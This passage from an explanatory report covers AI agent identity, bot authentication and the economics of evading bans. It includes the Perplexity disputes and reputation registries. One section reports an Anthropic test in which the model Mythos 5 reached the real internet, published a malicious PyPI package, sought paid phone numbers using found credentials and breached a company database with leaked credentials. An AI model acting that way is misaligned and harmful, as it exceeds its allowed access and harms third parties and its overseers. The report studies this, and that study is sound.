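In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of using "stealth, undeclared crawlers". Cloudflare had set up new websites with instructions for all crawlers to stay out, then asked Perplexity's search engine about them and received detailed answers. It alleged that when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, more requests came from changing network addresses, labeled as an ordinary Chrome browser. It estimated 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, alongside 20 to 25 million declared ones. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared requests.

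Perplexity replied that its agents were not crawlers and should not have to follow crawler rules, because they fetched pages in response to a question a user had just asked. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs remote browsers, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service.

The first argument is a reason for websites to admit Perplexity's agents, but it doesn't explain why an agent would need to look like Chrome. If the second argument is correct, most of the accusation is unfounded. Web Bot Auth would not have settled whether it is correct, because a signature can show that a request came from Perplexity, but an unsigned request could still have come from Perplexity too.

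If Cloudflare was right, the case fits the calculation well. Perplexity had nothing to gain by declaring itself on websites that had blocked its declared programs. By not declaring itself there, it risked its standing with all the other websites that relied on Cloudflare's list.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Identifying the assistant would not have gained Perplexity any access, because Amazon had already said it would refuse.

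Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the AI assistant in its Comet browser, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026) says that Amazon's brief on appeal called the tool "a textbook violation" of the law.

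The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August 2026. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The court concluded that, because the assistant acts only at the user's direction, the user was accessing Amazon with Perplexity's help, and Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* explains that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws.

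Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no general rule about AI agents or about liability under other kinds of law. The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it did not end the lawsuit. A court might treat an agent differently if it runs entirely on its operator's servers, without a user's browser.

For operators like Perplexity, the decision reduces L, at least for now, because it weakens one of the most serious legal threats against an undeclared assistant. Amazon may still block any agent it recognises. Such operators therefore have more reason to stay unrecognised, which gives websites more reason to offer benefits to agents that declare themselves.

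### What signing did for email and phone calls

Email went through a similar change about twenty years earlier. In a scheme called SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Another scheme, DKIM, works much like Web Bot Auth. The sender's mail server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature with a key that the domain's owner publishes.

Spammers adopted these checks quickly, because they could register their own domains and authenticate their mail correctly. In 2004 the security company CipherTrust reported that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF in the messages it examined. Treating a pass as a sign of good intentions would have been worse than ignoring the check.

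Email authentication lets a bank ask mail providers to reject messages that use its domain but have no valid signature and don't come from a server the bank has listed. This stops one kind of fraud, though not messages from a domain with a similar name. Authentication also lets providers keep a record of a domain's behaviour even when its mail comes from different servers. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required large senders to authenticate their mail and keep spam complaints low. Spammers can easily authenticate their mail, but doing so makes it possible to enforce the complaint limit, which is difficult for them to meet.

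Telephone companies sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which US rules required large providers to use from June 2021. The company that originates a call signs the caller's number and gives it one of three grades. A, the highest, means that the company knows the customer and that the customer may use that number. B means that it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number, and C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

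Unwanted callers can obtain real numbers and get valid signatures for them, and a careless phone company may give a good grade to a false number. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them, yet Lingo Telecom had signed them with grade A. The signature did not protect the people who answered, but it was a false statement by an identifiable company, and Lingo paid $1 million to settle the case with the Federal Communications Commission.

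Under Web Bot Auth, operators sign for themselves, so there is no third party like Lingo that vouches for them and can be fined. The system is closer to email, where signatures became valuable once receivers attached reputations to them and large providers refused unsigned bulk mail. The ticket shop cannot require a signature from every visitor the way Gmail requires authentication from every bulk sender. Legitimate bulk senders can all authenticate, but most of the shop's legitimate visitors are people using ordinary browsers, which do not sign requests. Until the shop can tell which unsigned visitors are agents, it has to let nearly all of them in.

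### Who decides which agents are welcome

Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* presents signing as a way for publishers to decide which bots they welcome. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, see a danger in giving publishers that choice. A government website could block a bot that tracks police activity, a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination, and a shop could block price-comparison services. The operators of these bots may all want to read public pages without the website knowing who they are.

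Many websites also let a much larger company decide which bots to admit. Cloudflare "manually approves" the services on its verified list, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. In 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. A small operator could sign every request correctly and still be shut out of thousands of websites whose owners never considered it. The working group knew of this risk. An early version of its charter, IETF's *DRAFT Charter*, ruled out any new "choke points" around the identity of bots, but under the approved version, the group only has to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

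Supporters of signing have a good answer to the charge that the protocol creates a gatekeeper. Anyone with a web address can publish a key without approval or a prior arrangement with a website, which a small operator may find much easier than buying its own block of network addresses. Anyone can also start a competing registry. But this doesn't help much if most websites use the same company's list, and although a signature lets a website recognise a small operator, it doesn't give the website any reason to admit that operator.

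Rescorla and Barnes propose hiding the operator's identity instead. A price-comparison bot would first register with an "anchor", an organisation that checks operators against a published policy. The policy might require operators to be registered companies or to pay $100. When the bot visits the ticket shop, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has the anchor's endorsement. It also sends a nullifier, much like the one in Maya's personhood credential, to show that it has not already used the endorsement there during the current period. The shop then issues a credential for a limited number of requests. The shop learns which anchor endorsed the bot, but not which bot it is.

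The shop could limit each endorsed bot's requests, but it could not single out a price-comparison service, ban a bot that misbehaved, or examine a particular bot's activity over time. Its only stronger response would be to stop accepting the anchor, which would shut out every other bot the anchor had approved. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that if registration is cheap, one bot can obtain several credentials, and a $100 fee would not deter a broker who makes hundreds of dollars per account. The anchors would gain some of the power that Cloudflare has now, since an operator that none of them accepted would have no credential to show.

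The design is at an early stage and has had little security analysis, but the working group is taking it seriously. The agenda for its July 2026 meeting gave the signature draft and the anonymous alternative 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

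## AI agents and fresh identities, 2025 to 2026

Signing requests does not stop a banned operator from returning under a new web address. Until recently, a person had to fill in the forms again and find a phone number for the confirmation code. An agent may now be able to do that work, and the best-documented attempt was accidental.

### An agent that needed an account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test the company ran in April 2026 to see how well its model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. The model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. Its instructions told it that it had no internet access but did not limit where it could look, and a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

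The model found a document instructing the company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. To do this, it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It found no free number, so it tried to pay for one, using credentials for online payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency, but failed. It then found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

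The phone number had been an obstacle, but its price stopped mattering once a single provider let people sign up without one. The identity cost of an account is the cost of the cheapest route the website accepts, and PyPI could close this route only by finding the provider and adding it to a blocklist.

PyPI's CAPTCHA then delayed the model for hours. Anthropic published the 1,022-page transcript of the session. Inc. Russia reports that about 150 pages concern CAPTCHAs, while Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) says hundreds. The model struggled with distorted letters and could not pick the odd animal out of a set of similar pictures. It was also so slow that, according to Inc. Russia, the token proving it had solved the puzzle kept expiring before it submitted the form. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you*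 reports that it got through only after it moved faster between the steps.

The older Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles in the *HLL* benchmark, but the benchmark scores each puzzle by itself. On PyPI, the answer was one step in a longer form with a time limit. A paid solving service would have charged a fraction of a cent, but the model had no money.

The agent had decided on the upload by about the 69th of its 1,881 actions and published the package sometime after the 1,395th. About 70% of the session came between the two. If each action cost 2 cents in computing (an invented figure), those 1,300 or so actions would have cost about $26, which is a lot for one account. But much of that money went to finding a way to get the account, and an operator who already knew which email provider worked could skip that search next time.

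PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but fifteen systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that automatically examine new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

### What Anthropic corrected in September

Anthropic said in July that the model had believed PyPI was part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The model had reasoned early on that uploading the package to the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that the internet it was using was fake.

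In September Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the model believed, because the claim was based on what the model wrote about itself. Researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action separately, and those copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly concluded this for only 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the session from just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that PyPI was real. The model acknowledged far more often that the target might be real, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before.

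An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload, but the model still looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the reruns.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the model had hidden its actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about those rates because the models' output correctly described the environment as simulated before they acted.

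The July account, since corrected, implied that an agent would have left PyPI alone if it had understood where it was. The later tests suggest that ordinary signs of a real website, such as a bot check or a genuine security certificate, may not be enough to make an agent stop.

### What agents chose and what people chose

In the PyPI case, people set the goal, told the model to attack a company and left the connection open. Nobody told it to open an account, look for a phone number or try to pay for one. It took those steps on its own to reach the goal. The case shows that an agent may try to obtain an identity when a task seems to require one. The model's steps were not whitewashing, because it had no ban to escape and needed only one account.

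The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents had used false identities. Anthropic left the incident from the institute's tests of Mythos 5 out of the September assessment and plans to examine those transcripts separately. Anthropic's first explanation of the PyPI case lasted less than two months, which is a good reason to wait for that work before deciding why the agents behaved as they did.

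People were mostly responsible for the multiplying identities on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The site soon listed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found its database exposed, with records of only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Few owners probably had close to that number, because Gal Nagli of Wiz said that his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts, which was possible because Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could sign up. If the total included all of those accounts, the other owners averaged about 59 agents each.

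People who ran several agents on Moltbook were not necessarily cheating, since nothing limited them to one each. But a thousand posts that agreed with each other could have come from one person's software rather than from a thousand people with separate views. Nagli's agent created accounts in bulk when instructed to, while Mythos 5 had struggled to create one on PyPI, mainly because PyPI checked new accounts and Moltbook hardly did.

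It matters to a website whether the agent or its operator wanted the new identity, because an operator who wants a thousand accounts will supply a budget. An agent acting without instructions has only the money and accounts its operator happened to give it, and Mythos 5 failed at the step that required payment.

### What an agent's identity can be tied to

A ban lasts only if the identity is tied to something the operator cannot cheaply replace. The table lists the main candidates. The phone prices are averages for one verification code in the year to July 2025, from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025. The company fee is what the UK's Companies House has charged for online registration since February 2026. The World ID price was alleged in press reports from 2023, and the remaining entries are typical retail terms.

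| Identity tied to | Price of a fresh one | Who can revoke it | Does a ban follow the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | Nothing | Each site can refuse it | No |
| Email address | Often nothing | Email provider | No |
| Domain | About $10 a year for a .com, less for some others | Domain registrar | No |
| Phone number | $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the US, $4.93 in Japan | Phone company | Rarely |
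| Payment account | Often nothing for another virtual card number | Bank or card company | Only if the bank tells the site who holds the card |
| Deposit | Whatever the site sets | Whoever holds it | No, but the operator loses the money |
| Model provider's account | An email address, often also a phone number and a card | Model provider | To every site the agent visits, until the operator gets another account or changes provider |
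| Verified company | £100 in the UK | Companies registrar | Only if the site also checks who runs the company |
| Verified person | $30, the alleged price of a World ID | Credential issuer | Yes, unless the operator replaces or borrows a credential |

The prices apply if the website allows one account per phone number and bans whole domains. If it bans only the address of a Web Bot Auth key file, a fresh identity costs almost nothing, because one domain can host many such files.

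The price of creating a blockchain account can have little to do with the risk of abuse. A key for the Ethereum network is free, but Xia and colleagues report that a common kind of programmable account takes 381,489 units of computation ("gas") to create, about 18 times as much as a simple payment. At illustrative prices of a billionth of an ether per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, creating the account would cost $1.14. That cost would rise when the network was busy and fall when it was quiet, regardless of what the agents were doing.

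Revoking an identity and banning its operator are also separate powers, and often belong to different organisations. A ticket shop can refuse a phone number but cannot cancel it, and the phone company that can cancel it may not know that anyone used it to evade a ban. Unusually, the model provider sees much of what an agent does on every website, so one complaint could end the agent's access everywhere. But unless the provider pays for stricter checks, it knows its customer only through the anchors higher up the table, such as an email address and a card.

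Verifying a company does not reliably identify the people behind it. A company is legally separate from its owners, so they can lawfully dissolve it and found another. The UK began requiring directors to verify their identities in November 2025, which lets websites link a company to a verified person. If a website records only the company's number, the same owner can return with a new identity by registering another company for £100.

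### When a ban stops paying for itself

Whitewashing is profitable when G > s(C + D), where G is the gain from cheating, s is the probability that the operator wants to continue, C is the cost of a new identity, and D is what a newcomer forgoes by being distrusted. An invented example shows how the prices in the table compare with this condition.

Suppose each abusive action by an agent earns its operator $0.50, and the website bans an identity after 20 such actions on average. One identity then yields an average of $10, which is G. The operator is certain to want to continue, so s is 1, and the website trusts newcomers fully, so D is zero. Taking a fresh identity is therefore profitable whenever it costs less than $10.

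Fifty cents is a plausible size for a transaction between agents. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) cites a marketplace where 69,000 bots made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, an average of about 30 cents.

| Identity | Price | Profit if banned after 20 actions | Actions needed to cover the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | $0 | $10.00 | 0 |
| US phone number | $0.26 | $9.74 | 1 |
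| Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $5.07 | 10 |
| .com domain | $10 | $0 | 20 |
| World ID | $30 | −$20 | 60 |
| UK company | About $130 | −$120 | 260 |

Banning faster helps, but much less where identities are cheap. If the website halved the time to a ban, each identity would yield $5. An operator would lose money on the domain and make 7 cents on the Japanese number, but would still make $4.74 on the US number. If the website banned every identity after a single abusive action, the operator would still make 24 cents on the US number. To stop an operator who uses US numbers, the website would have to prevent the first abusive action or require an anchor that costs more than 50 cents.

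Larger gains can exceed every price in the table. The ticket broker REPS allegedly made a profit of about $640 per account, which would have covered any of these identities.

An operator can also spread the price of a credential over several websites. If ten websites accept the same $30 credential and don't share their bans, the operator pays $3 per website and can earn $10 on each before the credential is used up. Sharing bans would restore the full price, but the unlinkable pseudonyms of personhood credentials prevent this. A mistaken ban would also do much more harm if ten websites copied it.

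Limiting what new identities can do raises D. Suppose that an identity can do nothing valuable in its first 20 actions, and that each abusive action carries a 5% risk of a ban, so an identity still lasts an average of 20 abusive actions. An operator who starts abusing the site immediately would lose 64% of its identities before they could earn anything, and the average yield per identity would fall from $10 to about $3.60.

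A patient operator would do better by having its agent behave well for 20 actions before misbehaving. If a harmless action cost 1 cent in computing, the probation would cost 20 cents and leave a profit of $9.80. Waiting is a serious deterrent for a person, who has other things to do, but an operator can have a thousand agents wait at the same time. A newcomer limit deters agents only when getting through it costs a meaningful amount, such as a 50-cent fee on each of 20 purchases. That would bring D to $10 and remove the profit, but every honest newcomer would also pay $10.

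A deposit treats honest newcomers better. If each agent deposits $15 and forfeits it when banned, the abusive operator loses a net $5 per identity, while an honest one gets the money back. If the website wrongly banned one honest agent in fifty, honest operators would lose an average of 30 cents per agent. The deposit still ties up money, which matters to someone with little of it. The website would also profit from each ban, so somebody else should probably hold the deposits or hear appeals.

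### Registries that remember

Some proposals try to keep the record attached to the operator instead of making new identities harder to get. MolTrust, a registry that Kroehl's own company has run since March 2026, carries over an operator's past violations when the operator registers a new agent. Each agent has an identifier controlled by a key, and the registry links that identifier to a "principal", the party responsible for the agent. If the ticket shop reported Errand's agent for fraud, Errand could register a new agent, but the new agent would inherit the violation.

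This would block the easiest way to escape the record, provided that Errand could not also return as a new principal. If becoming a principal takes only another key, the operator can still escape the record with one extra step. If it takes a passport check, the record may follow the operator, but mostly because of the passport check.

The registry also tries to discount agents that vouch for one another. It heavily penalizes an agent whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields of business, such as travel and music. It counts two agents as one cluster if their sets of endorsers overlap by at least 80%. By the usual measure of overlap, two agents with ten endorsers each and nine in common share nine of eleven, or 82%, and count as one cluster. With eight in common, they share eight of twelve, or 67%, and count as independent. An operator with plenty of free endorsers could vary them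 enough to stay under the threshold. Honest agents could cross it by accident if, for instance, the same ten members of a small trade association had endorsed them all.

MolTrust also requires signatures from two different keys on the record of each interaction, which Kroehl argues makes forgery expensive. This makes it hard to invent an interaction with someone else, but it is a weak defence against an operator who owns both keys.

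These rules have barely been tested. The registry holds only dozens of agents, and Kroehl acknowledges that its thresholds are rules of thumb, untested against adversaries at scale. Earlier theorists also expected fake accounts to cluster together, but most of those on Renren did not.

Johnson's voting system for shared knowledge bases relies on limiting newcomers. Leaving aside the discount for old evidence, an agent's reputation is (good outcomes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2). An agent with three good outcomes and twelve bad ones scores 4/17, or 0.24. A fresh identity has no outcomes and scores 1/2, so any agent below 1/2 could improve its score by starting again. The system therefore gives newcomers the minimum voting weight whatever their score. They also cannot review other agents' contributions.

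In the simulation, 82.6% of the entries that the system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under simple majority voting. With more hostile agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. The simulated population was fixed, so no agent could whitewash its record by leaving and returning under a new name, and the system's penalties for misconduct never took effect. The results provide decent evidence for weighting votes by reputation but almost none about whitewashing.

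Johnson concedes that enough cheap identities can outweigh trusted agents. If a newcomer's vote counted for a twentieth of a trusted agent's, 801 fresh identities would outvote 40 trusted agents. Those identities would cost nothing if each needed only a key, about $208 if each needed a US phone number, and $8,010 if each carried a $10 fee. Keeping newcomers out of reviews would delay such an attack, but Johnson calls the delay a weak barrier against a patient attacker. He recommends limiting how quickly anyone can create identities and charging operators to register.

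He also points out that an agent may learn nothing from a penalty, because many agents keep no memory from one task to the next. Unlike a banned person, who may feel embarrassed or learn to behave, an agent may start its next task unaware of the ban. The system has to enforce the penalty itself, and any deterrent has to work on the operator.

A third design ties every agent to a human owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes recording the owner's identifier alongside the agent's, together with a signed statement of what the agent may do and for how long. Its theorem on "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance" proves that nobody without an agent's private key can pass as that agent. The theorem does not cover someone who registers a thousand valid agents, which the paper leaves to a separate argument about registration costs. Owners may use existing identifiers such as an email address, so the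 chain of accountability could end at the kind of free address that Mythos 5 used on PyPI.

Each design relies on a different party or mechanism. Johnson assumes a single trusted program that enforces the rules. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* avoids a trusted intermediary by keeping the records on a blockchain, which protects them from alteration but does not reveal whether two owners are the same person. MolTrust's registry belongs to one company. Kroehl proposes a test that anyone could recompute from published data, so that outsiders could check such companies. It would require, among other things, at least 101 qualifying organisations in four separate clusters, with no organisation holding more than 10% of the voting weight. Preparations for the test are unfinished, and it would show only whether a registrar had followed its own rules, so its records could still name the wrong people.

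Blockchain registries may also make it easier to buy a good reputation. Xia and colleagues describe a proposed standard that represents each agent as an NFT, a unique token that its owner can normally sell. If the agent's reputation transfers with the token, an operator with a bad record can avoid the limits placed on newcomers by buying an established agent with a good record. This is worthwhile if the agent's price is less than the operator would lose under those limits.

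### Operators who run the model themselves

An account with a model provider is the anchor with the widest reach, but an operator doesn't need one to download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy) and run it on their own hardware. No provider can then suspend the agent, and no one besides the operator watches what it does. Anthropic judges that the cyber safeguards on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, including the one on PyPI, but a person running an open-weight model can leave such safeguards out.

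Identifying the model hardly helps. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes recording a fingerprint computed from the model's parameters, but every agent that runs the same release has the same fingerprint. Banning that fingerprint would block all of them, and an abusive operator could get a new one by changing the parameters slightly. Because operators want to keep the parameters private, the paper's design doesn't recheck them after registration, but looks for changes in behaviour, such as slower answers or more refusals. That could catch an operator who swaps models behind an established name, but a newly registered agent would be compared only with its own new baseline.

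Some of these operators rent computers to run their models, so a hosting company can close their accounts, although it sees less of what the agent does than a model provider would. Operators with their own machines can avoid that too, and then only have to meet the website's requirements, such as a phone number, a deposit or a verified owner.

A website could require more of agents that have no provider behind them. In the worked example, a $15 deposit from each would make abuse unprofitable, and the website would not need to know which model an agent used. But the deposit would also fall on the many people who run their own models for privacy or because they cannot afford a provider's prices. A self-hosted agent in an ordinary browser could also avoid the deposit by posing as a person, and its operator would then pay only what the website charges people for a new account.
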